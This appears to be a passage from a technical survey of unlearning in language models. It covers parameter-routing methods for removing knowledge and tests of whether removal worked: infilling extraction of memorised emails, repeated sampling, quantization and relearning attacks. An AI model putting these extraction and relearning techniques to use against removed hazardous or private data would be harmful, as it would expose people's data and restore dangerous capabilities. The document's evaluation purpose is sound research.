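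Recovery took 50 training steps for RMU, 325 for the weak filter, and 350 for both the strict filter and SGTM. SGTM is therefore seven times as robust as RMU, as claimed, but only as robust as strict filtering. SGTM's general knowledge was slightly worse, which might by itself slow retraining, so the team also retrained filtered models from earlier checkpoints with the same general loss as SGTM. In this comparison, SGTM recovered in about as many steps as the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster at first, so SGTM had probably removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

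### Sinks for repeated passages

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested strict gradient masks as a way for models to learn general language from repeated passages without memorising them. When repeated text could update only one group of neurons and other text only another, the model learned more slowly. Deleting the neurons reserved for repeated text also did more harm the longer training went on. The general neurons had adapted to their presence, even though the two groups never learned from the same text. SGTM's rule for labelled retain text should reduce this dependence, but it covered only a tenth to a quarter of the harmless text in the main experiments.

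Their alternative trains most neurons on all the text, without a gradient mask. Each passage also activates its own fixed selection from a pool of *sink* neurons. In the shared neurons, updates from other passages tend to overwrite what is specific to one passage. The sink neurons retain this information because they are active for fewer passages. Once they predict the passage well, the shared neurons have little left to learn from it, much as $g$ barely moved in the Seoul example.

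In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new passages. The models predicted new text as well, or nearly as well, as models trained in the ordinary way. The remaining gap shows that the shared neurons still held some of the memorised text.

The method depends on recognising repetitions, because a passage must switch on the same sinks each time it appears. In smaller tests, it still worked when 10% of repetitions were given the wrong identity, but it worked much less well at 50%.

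### One set of sinks for each Wikipedia article

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) extended sinks from repeated passages to whole sources. The model, called NULLs, has 1 billion parameters and treats each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. Each feed-forward layer has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks. The article's title seeds a random number generator that selects which 100 sinks are active. To forget an article, the developer activates the sinks of the most similar other article instead of its own.

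The team tested 200 facts from each category with fill-in-the-blank questions. Recall of facts that appeared in only one article mostly vanished when that article's sinks were turned off, while recall of facts from several articles barely changed. Some single-article facts survived, but a retrained reference model could also predict these. NPO and gradient ascent reduced recall of both kinds of fact at similar rates.

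To test a larger source, they trained a second model with 1 billion parameters on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. With the books' sinks turned off, the model matched a retrained reference on the books' text, on questions about them and under prompts optimised to extract passages. It also relearned the books at the same rate as the reference, whereas ten training steps undid NPO on an ordinary model. NULLs averaged 56.0% on four general tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

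These tests switched sinks off but left their weights in place. Anyone with the model's weights and code can work out an article's sinks from its title and switch them back on, so this only suppresses the knowledge unless the developer also sets those sinks' weights to zero.

Zeroing an article's sinks is awkward because articles share them. Two articles share an average of 1.25 sinks per layer, and zeroing one article's sinks removes at least one sink from about 72% of the others. Each of those articles would lose little from a single deletion, but after 100 deletions about 72% of the pool of sinks would be gone. Permanent deletion is therefore better suited to removing one large source, such as the Harry Potter books, than to handling thousands of individual requests.

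In the tests of stored knowledge, the model also had the correct article's sinks switched on. In ordinary use, something has to use the user's question to choose an article, and a wrong choice could make the model seem to have forgotten knowledge it still stores.

### Modules for dangerous subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses *gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM) to separate knowledge of broad subjects. It adds a small module to every feed-forward network for each sensitive subject. Training on text about that subject updates its module and, at an adjustable rate, the general parameters. An operator can then keep the virology modules for a biosecurity laboratory and delete them for everyone else.

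Researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a subject's module removed the knowledge nearly as well as never training on that subject, and this held up when the model was trained further on it. One training run gives 16 possible combinations of the four modules, and the virology module worked equally well alone or with the others switched on.

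A simpler design did about as well in this test. It trained a model on filtered text, then added knowledge of each subject through a separate set of small adapters. Reserving parameters from the start helped mainly when half the training data had no labels. In that case, GRAM removed more knowledge than either filtering or the adapters, as expected from absorption.

### Whether the knowledge was ever local

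These results show that training can make knowledge local, but not that it is local in an ordinary model. The experiments on memorization sinks suggest that it isn't for natural text. Ghosal and colleagues trained ordinary models on either 100 repeated stories or repeated strings of random tokens, then used two methods to find and delete the neurons responsible. Deleting the neurons chosen by one method, the integrated-gradient score behind knowledge neurons, removed the random strings effectively but worked less well on the stories and did more damage to other text. Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear model, that gradient descent reuses features of general language to memorise natural text, even when separate features are available.

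*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests the effect of training more directly. It describes six models with 254 million parameters that use SGTM for different shares of their training steps, from none to all. In models trained with more SGTM, knowledge of biology is less entangled with other knowledge, which affects how much damage unlearning does. A developer can therefore vary how separate the two are by changing how the model learns biology.

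Even with SGTM, part of the apparent removal is a failure to learn. In the Wikipedia experiment, the compute penalty on biology was 99% after deletion, but it was already 85% before. The 64 neurons and one head per layer had learned only about as much biology as an ordinary model learns with 15% of the compute. A looser version with 256 neurons, which also let biology text update the embeddings and the second feed-forward matrices, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after. This is better evidence of localisation because the model had learned most of the biology and then lost it, but it removed less than leaving the biology articles out of training did.

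Slow relearning is evidence that the remaining parameters lack the knowledge, but only a comparison before and after deletion can show that the knowledge was localised in the deleted ones. A model trained on filtered data also relearns slowly, although it was never trained on the missing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi used gradient ascent during pretraining without reserving any parameters, and the compute needed to undo it still grew more than fivefold from their smallest model to their largest.

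### Knowledge that two subjects share

Medicine and biology share some knowledge, such as how cells divide. Deleting the dedicated parameters makes the model worse at medicine if they hold this shared knowledge, but leaves some biology in the model if the general parameters hold it. SGTM's 38% penalty on the neighbouring subjects is consistent with the dedicated parameters holding it. Some of that penalty is unavoidable, since even the weak filter had a penalty of 7%.

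NULLs resolves the conflict by keeping what sources share. Suppose Ji-Yeon Park's birthplace appears both in her own article and in one about Seoul's writers. The shared neurons can learn it from both, and switching off her article leaves the fact in place. A reference model retrained without her article would also learn it from the other one, so this is the right outcome when a publisher withdraws one text. If she wants the fact itself removed, the developer would need to group every text that states it into one source before training.

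Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering can separate them cleanly. Even with reserved parameters, the developer still has to decide which knowledge to keep and which to delete.

### Choices fixed before training

The developer also has to decide which knowledge goes into removable parameters before knowing what people will ask to have removed. If a model has only a biology module, the developer can't easily remove its cybersecurity knowledge. NULLs allows finer requests because every article has its own sinks, but Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle requests that don't match a predefined source.

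*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to relax this limit for models that are already pretrained. Its method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, or *experts*. REX adds new experts and moves dangerous knowledge into them. SGTM's gradient mask is not enough, because it keeps new text from updating the original experts but does not remove the knowledge already in them. REX therefore adds two mechanisms, one acting on activations and one on routing, to move that knowledge out. Together, they leave less of it behind than the mask alone.

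Training a pretrained model to follow instructions could also move some of the knowledge back into the general parameters, if it updates them on answers about biology. Companies normally do this training, but neither the NULLs nor the GRAM experiments covered it.

### Evidence from larger models

SGTM's main results come from models of 64 million and 254 million parameters, which Shilov and colleagues considered too small for meaningful scores on WMDP. GRAM's results cover seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between retained and removed knowledge widened as models grew, and larger models recovered less virology knowledge when trained on virology again.

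Both sets of comparisons use loss, which measures how well a model predicts text but is weak evidence of whether it could help someone carry out a dangerous task. GRAM's scores are also relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models still predicted virology text better after deletion than the smaller ones.

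## Testing whether the knowledge is gone

Average loss on virology text can't show whether a model still knows a particular fact. To find out, an evaluator can start with tests that need only the model's answers and finish with tests that change its weights. The evaluator can stop as soon as a test reveals the fact, but a test that doesn't reveal it is weaker evidence, because each test checks for the knowledge in only one way.

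The evaluator should also run each test on the original model, to see what the test can detect, and on a model retrained without the forgotten text, if there is one, to see how much it can guess.

### Questions, paraphrases and reversals

The easiest test is to ask the model "Where was Ji-Yeon Park born?" and read the answer. Most unlearning methods rely on this test. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, methods that change the weights assume that held-out questions are enough to reveal any remaining knowledge.

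If the model answers "Seoul" far more often than the reference does, it still has the fact. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the fact is gone, because "Seoul" may be the model's second choice. Getting none of 100 such questions right doesn't rule out leaks either, since a model that answers 3% of them correctly has about a 5% chance of that result.

Paraphrases test whether training changed the response to only one wording. Reversed questions, such as "Which author was born in Seoul?", test the link in the other direction. They can expose a good deal of remaining knowledge, as they did in the PERMU tests. A next-token model may fail them even before treatment because of the reversal curse, so the evaluator should count only those the original model could answer.

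### Filling a gap from both sides

In all these questions, the context comes before the answer. A masked diffusion model can fill in "Seoul" from any combination of the words around it, but the prompt "Ji-Yeon Park was born in" tests only one combination. The model may fail on that prompt and still produce "Seoul" from other combinations, so a left-to-right test can underestimate how much knowledge remains.

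Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B for five passes on each of three collections: 10,000 general texts, 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and 10,000 prompt-response pairs. They then hid parts of the training texts and had the models fill them in, to measure how much the position of the visible text matters.

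The table shows the share of email addresses that the models recovered exactly after fine-tuning on the Enron emails. The first four rows use passages of 100 tokens with 50 visible.

| Visible text | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 tokens | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Last 50 tokens | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| First 25 and last 25 | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Middle 50 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Everything before the address | 16.3% | 2.9% |
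| Everything except the address | 40.5% | 10.8% |

Showing both ends of a passage roughly tripled recovery without revealing any more text. The jump in the last row is harder to interpret because the model sees more text there and can infer from the number of blanks how many tokens the address has. An attacker with a redacted document might not know that number.

Most of the recovered addresses came from memory. Before fine-tuning, LLaDA filled in only 1.4% of them correctly when it could see the rest of the text. For phone numbers, the share filled in correctly rose from 0.3% before fine-tuning to 28.9% after.

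On the general texts, LLaDA recovered all 50 hidden tokens exactly in only 0.18% of passages when given the beginning and 0.41% when given both ends. With 50 random tokens visible, it filled in 56% of the hidden tokens correctly but completed only 0.37% of passages without an error. Counting correct tokens would therefore greatly overstate how much text an attacker could extract.

LLaDA also reconstructed the whole prompt from the response in 3.4% of cases, compared with 10.3% when reconstructing the response from the prompt.

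The choice of test changes which type of model seems to leak more. The next-token model Llama-2-7B recovered 35.9% of addresses from the text before them, more than twice LLaDA's share. LLaDA moved slightly ahead when given the text on both sides. A next-token model can also make some use of later text. When Wang and Asokan sampled 16 candidates from Llama-2 and kept the one that made the whole passage most probable, it recovered about 50%. An evaluator can use the same method to run a two-sided test on any next-token model.

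Generation settings also affect how much a model recovers. LLaDA recovered more email addresses when it used more steps, and when it kept its most confident predictions at each step instead of random ones. A test with fast settings may therefore miss knowledge that slower generation would reveal. Further training on unrelated instructions reduced the recovery of email addresses but mostly did not affect the recovery of phone numbers.

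Wang and Asokan tested memorised text in models that had not undergone unlearning, so their figures don't measure what MDU or EMDU leaves behind. Their results are still a reason to test those methods with text on both sides of the gap.

The text after a gap must not give away the answer. "Ji-Yeon Park was born in ___ and left at six" is a fairer test than "Ji-Yeon Park was born in ___, the South Korean capital."

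### Asking the same question many times

Evaluators usually read one answer to each question, made by picking the most probable token at every position. Chat systems often sample instead, so a less probable answer sometimes appears. If each answer has probability $p$ of revealing the fact, the chance of at least one leak in $k$ independent answers is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each answer has a 2% chance of revealing the fact, a user who generates 100 answers has about an 87% chance of seeing it at least once ($1-0.98^{100}$).

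*Leak@k* turns this into a measure for unlearned models. It gives each answer a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for how much it reveals, and takes the expected score of the worst of $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

Drawing only $k$ answers and keeping the worst gives a noisy estimate. The method therefore draws a larger number $n$ and averages over every possible group of $k$. If the score is simply yes or no and $c$ of the answers leak, the estimate is

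$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of 200 answers leak, the estimated chance that at least one of ten answers leaks is 18.7%. The formula for independent answers gives 18.3% at the same 2% leak rate.

The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B on the task of forgetting 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors, with 200 answers per question and no restriction on sampling. An answer counted as a leak if another language model judged that the correct answer followed from it.

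| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The reference model was never trained on the forgotten authors, yet it answers most of the questions correctly at least once in 128 tries. Many of these "leaks" are therefore guesses, and a leak rate that rises with the number of tries, $k$, isn't in itself a sign of failed unlearning. The gap between a treated model and the reference is more informative. NPO closes 69% of the gap between the original model and the reference with one answer per question, but 53% with 128, so repeated sampling does expose knowledge that a single answer misses.

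One question was about the main subject of Ji-Yeon Park's books, which is leadership. The NPO model's single answer was geology, but the most revealing of its 128 answers named leadership. The reference model's most revealing answer was still psychology.

The averages also hide differences between questions. If the reference had a 16.9% chance of answering each question correctly, 128 attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer to every question. It answered only 62.2% of questions correctly at least once, so its correct guesses must be concentrated on some questions. An average leak rate of 2% could mean that every fact leaks occasionally, or that one fact in 50 leaks every time and the rest never do. The second case is worse for the person concerned, and only results for individual questions can reveal it.

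RULE, the method proposed in *Leak@k*, samples answers during unlearning and adds the ones that leak to the forget set. It almost eliminates leaks. But it goes too far by the standard of the retrained reference, which has to guess and still answers correctly much more often than the unlearned model.

Sampling settings can hide a leak. The *top-p* setting restricts each choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. At 0.2, this set often contains only one token, because the most likely token often has a probability above 0.2 by itself. Sampling more answers then reveals little, even at a high temperature, which normally makes sampling more random. On TOFU, leaks rose with the number of answers when top-p was high, even at a low temperature. Evaluators should therefore report both top-p and temperature.

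### Knowledge derived from the forgotten text

The tests so far use facts stated in the forget set. A developer may also want the model to lose what it inferred from that text. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether success on the forget set extends to those inferences. They used NPO and RMU to make three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters unlearn a fantasy novel, toxic comments and the biology texts from WMDP.

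The test used 100 newly generated sentences for each model and forget set. A copy of the original model was trained further on the forget set, and the two models were then used together to rephrase the set's sentences, favouring words that the copy found more likely. An optimisation step pushed the new sentences away from the forget set in the model's internal representation. A sentence was kept only if it was fluent, far enough from the forget set, and clearly more probable after training on that set. The last condition was meant to show that the sentence contains something the model can learn from the forgotten text.

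Jia and colleagues then applied seven measures of forgetting to both sets of sentences. These included the probability of the text, signs that the model had trained on it, and how well an adversarial prompt could recover it. They counted a disagreement when a measure's averages for the two sets differed by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 61.1% of the 126 combinations of model, forget set, unlearning method and measure.

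The measures disagreed most often for the novel (38 of 42 cases), followed by biology (22 of 42) and toxic comments (17 of 42). In 68 of the 77 disagreements, the new sentences seemed less forgotten than the original text. Most of the other nine came from one measure, which compares a sentence's probability with how far a compression program can shrink it. By that measure, the new biology sentences always seemed more thoroughly forgotten than the original text.

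These results are good evidence that a score on the forget set doesn't carry over to related text, but weaker evidence that the knowledge remains in the model after unlearning. Jia and colleagues chose sentences that were already fairly probable under the original model, and they had no model retrained without the forget set to show how probable those sentences would be otherwise. Training on a novel can also make a sentence more probable because their styles are similar, even if the sentence contains no fact from the book.

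An earlier experiment in the same study used fan fiction based on the novel. The fan fiction least similar to the novel seemed the least forgotten. But the model had trained on the fan fiction too, so a model retrained without the novel would also have learned much of it. As with Ji-Yeon Park's birthplace in a second article, the right result depends on whether the developer wants to remove a text or everything one could learn from it.

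### Knowledge that should stay or return

Questions about closely related people and subjects test whether a method has also removed knowledge it should have kept. After Ji-Yeon Park's birthplace is removed from a model, the model should still answer correctly when asked where other Korean authors were born. General tests such as MMLU can miss this damage. In the ReLearn experiments, gradient ascent barely changed MMLU accuracy but destroyed most of the related knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

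Damage to the model also makes other results hard to compare, because a broken model outputs few facts. A fair comparison sets a limit on the damage and measures how much knowledge each method can remove within it.

If the forgotten text contained errors, the model should also get its earlier knowledge back. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) designed *RESTOR* to test this. They started with Llama-3 8B, which correctly answered 65.8% of 1,051 questions about 50 famous people. They trained it on 3,000 passages with false facts about these people, each repeated about 60 times. They then tried to make it unlearn the passages, using methods that had no access to the correct answers.

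In one version, each false passage also contained four correct facts about other subjects. Training on these passages lowered accuracy to 45.7%. NPO brought it back to 63.4%, while gradient ascent lowered it further to 35.3%. A third method, which pushes the model's predictions away from those of the corrupted model, gave 42.0%.

The next table shows what happened to individual answers. The first three columns of figures cover facts the original model knew but the false passages overwrote. The last column covers facts the model still knew after the false training.

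| Method | Correct answer returned | Different wrong answer | False answer unchanged | Surviving knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| Pushing predictions away | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% | 26.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% | 32.1% |

If a test measured only whether the false answers had gone, NPO would score 94% and gradient ascent 88%. These scores are similar, but NPO restored more than three times as many correct answers.

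This result also suggests that a new fact doesn't necessarily displace an old one. Sixty repetitions of a false birthplace changed the model's answer, but NPO could usually recover the true one without the correct answer being supplied, so the model must have retained it. Similarly, a model trained to say "Lima" may still retain "Seoul".

However, the conditions favoured recovery. Rezaei and colleagues added the false facts by training a small set of extra parameters, and restricted unlearning to parameters of the same kind. They also found recovery was more common for types of fact the original model recalled well, such as citizenship, than for causes of death or awards.

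Recovery failed when the false training was less orderly, with the names of five of the people replacing common names in unrelated Wikipedia passages. Accuracy on those five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no recovery method raised it above 32.4%.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, which is called *quantization*. This can accidentally undo unlearning. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and the stored version keeps only one decimal place. Both values become 0.5, so the change disappears. Methods that make small changes to many weights are the most likely to be undone this way.

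In the ReLearn tests, lowering the precision of a model's weights brought back some of the private facts that NPO had suppressed. The test is quick and needs no training data, so it is worth running on any model whose weights will be public. If the facts return, they were still in the weights. A negative result doesn't show that they were removed, because the changes made by unlearning may have been large enough to survive rounding.

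### Retraining on other facts

The most demanding test is a *relearning test*, which trains the treated model further to see whether the knowledge comes back. If the evaluator trains on "Ji-Yeon Park was born in Seoul" and the model then answers "Seoul", the new training may have taught it the fact, so the answer doesn't show that the original knowledge survived. Using very little data reduces this risk, but also makes the test less likely to recover knowledge that remains. The number of training steps to recovery is also hard to interpret without knowing how many steps a model with no trace of the fact would need.

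Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by retraining on different facts from the ones they test:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into a training part $T$ and a test part $V$.
4. Retrain the model on $T$ only, then ask about $V$.

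One dataset lists events of the 20th century with their years. The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so retraining the model on some of the dates after unlearning can't teach it the rest. But if unlearning only suppressed the model's knowledge of the dates, retraining on some of them may make it give the others too.

Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from chance variation in training. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, the *mutual information* between the treated weights and the answer must be zero:

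$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

The retraining test can show that this condition fails, but it can't prove that it holds.

Deeb and Roger tested gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on false answers, mainly on Llama-3 8B. They used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Unlearning used plain statements, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method that only changed the response to one format would fail. They chose settings that reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%. Their measure of success for the attack is

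$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the treated model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The original model gets the same retraining, so the ratio of the two models' scores accounts for any benefit from practising the question format, but not for guessing. If the original scores 65% on four-choice questions, a model that guesses at random has a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% is far above that, but lower rates may partly reflect guessing.

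Deeb and Roger also found signs that tests on facts added by fine-tuning overestimate how robust unlearning is. This is a concern for TOFU because models learn about its invented authors through fine-tuning. A good result on TOFU may not carry over to facts learned in pretraining.

### Why matching outputs isn't enough

A model can give the same answers as a retrained reference and still fail a relearning test. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) shows this with an idealised form of unlearning, in which a model with an unwanted ability is trained to imitate one that never learned it. The model's behaviour changed as intended, but a little further training restored the ability. The ability was much harder to restore in a new model that started from random weights and learned from an unlearned model's outputs. Those outputs can pass on the desired behaviour without passing on knowledge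 that remains in the unlearned model's weights. Training a new model takes far more computing than ordinary unlearning.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why unlearned knowledge is so easy to recover. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's activations vary most. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few *dominant components* account for most of the variation on the forget set, and many *minor components* account for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed activations along the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the minor components.

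They derive this pattern from a simplified linear model of training. With $\sigma_k^2$ for the variance along component $k$, $T_r$ for the number of retraining steps and $c$ for a constant, the share of the change that retraining reverses is about

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

If $cT_r = 3$, retraining reverses 95% of the change along a component with variance 1 and 3% along one with variance 0.01. An attacker would need 100 times as many steps to reverse 95% of the change along the second component.

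Their method, *minor component unlearning* (MCU), therefore removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design. In the table for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, "MLP Breaking" is a loss that pushes the outputs of feed-forward networks away from their original direction. "Gradient filter" is an existing technique that removes dominant components from the updates.

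| Method | Before retraining | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking with gradient filter | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with gradient filter and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MCU adds little to RMU alone but does much better with the gradient filter, leaving the model only 6.6 points above chance after retraining. Xiao and colleagues highlight the rise in accuracy during retraining, which MCU cuts from 17.0 to 5.7 points. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because the model without MCU started below chance, at 20.2%, so part of its rise was a return to guessing. MCU lowered accuracy after retraining, which matters more, by 5.6 points.

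A control experiment supports their explanation. Removing the same number of random components instead of the dominant ones left accuracy at 37.6% after retraining, no better than without MCU. The combined method also did best on the biology questions and the historical dates, at 26.4% and 30.9%. Xiao and colleagues haven't tested whether its effects survive quantization.

Methods that act during pretraining, such as SGTM and hiding tokens, did better than RMU in other relearning tests. But those tests trained the models on the unwanted subject itself, so they partly measured how fast a model can learn the subject from scratch.

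### Four kinds of wrong answer

Most of these tests produce a single average, such as the share of correct answers. A low average can come from a model that refuses to answer, writes nonsense, returns nothing or confidently states a falsehood. On WMDP's biology questions, NPO had a leak score of zero for written answers because the model produced gibberish. When the multiple-choice version offered "I don't know" as a fifth option, the same model picked it more than 90% of the time. EMDU's near-zero scores on TOFU came mostly from empty answers.

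A nonsensical answer suggests that the removal damaged the model, while a refusal or an empty answer can reveal that someone asked for the data to be removed. A confident false answer may mislead the user, but a reference model retrained without the data would often give one too.

A results table should therefore count each kind of answer separately and also include the results of the stronger tests. The invented figures below show the percentage of 100 forgotten facts with each outcome. The last column covers only facts left out of the retraining.

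| Model | Correct | False but fluent | Refusal | Nonsense | Empty | Correct at least once in 100 answers | Correct after retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 | 90 |
| Retrained reference | 5 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 85 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Model C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 30 | 80 |
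| Model D | 5 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 80 |

All four treated models answer correctly as often as the reference, so they would look equally successful on an ordinary forget score. Model B also scores well under repeated sampling, but only because it can no longer write a proper answer. Model D matches the reference in the first five columns, and only the last two show that it still has the facts.

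The evaluator has to decide in advance how to count partly correct answers, such as a birth date with only the day wrong, which is still a leak. For a masked diffusion model, the table also needs a column for prompts with text on both sides of the gap. Neither the MDU nor the EMDU experiments included a relearning test, so the last column would be empty for both.
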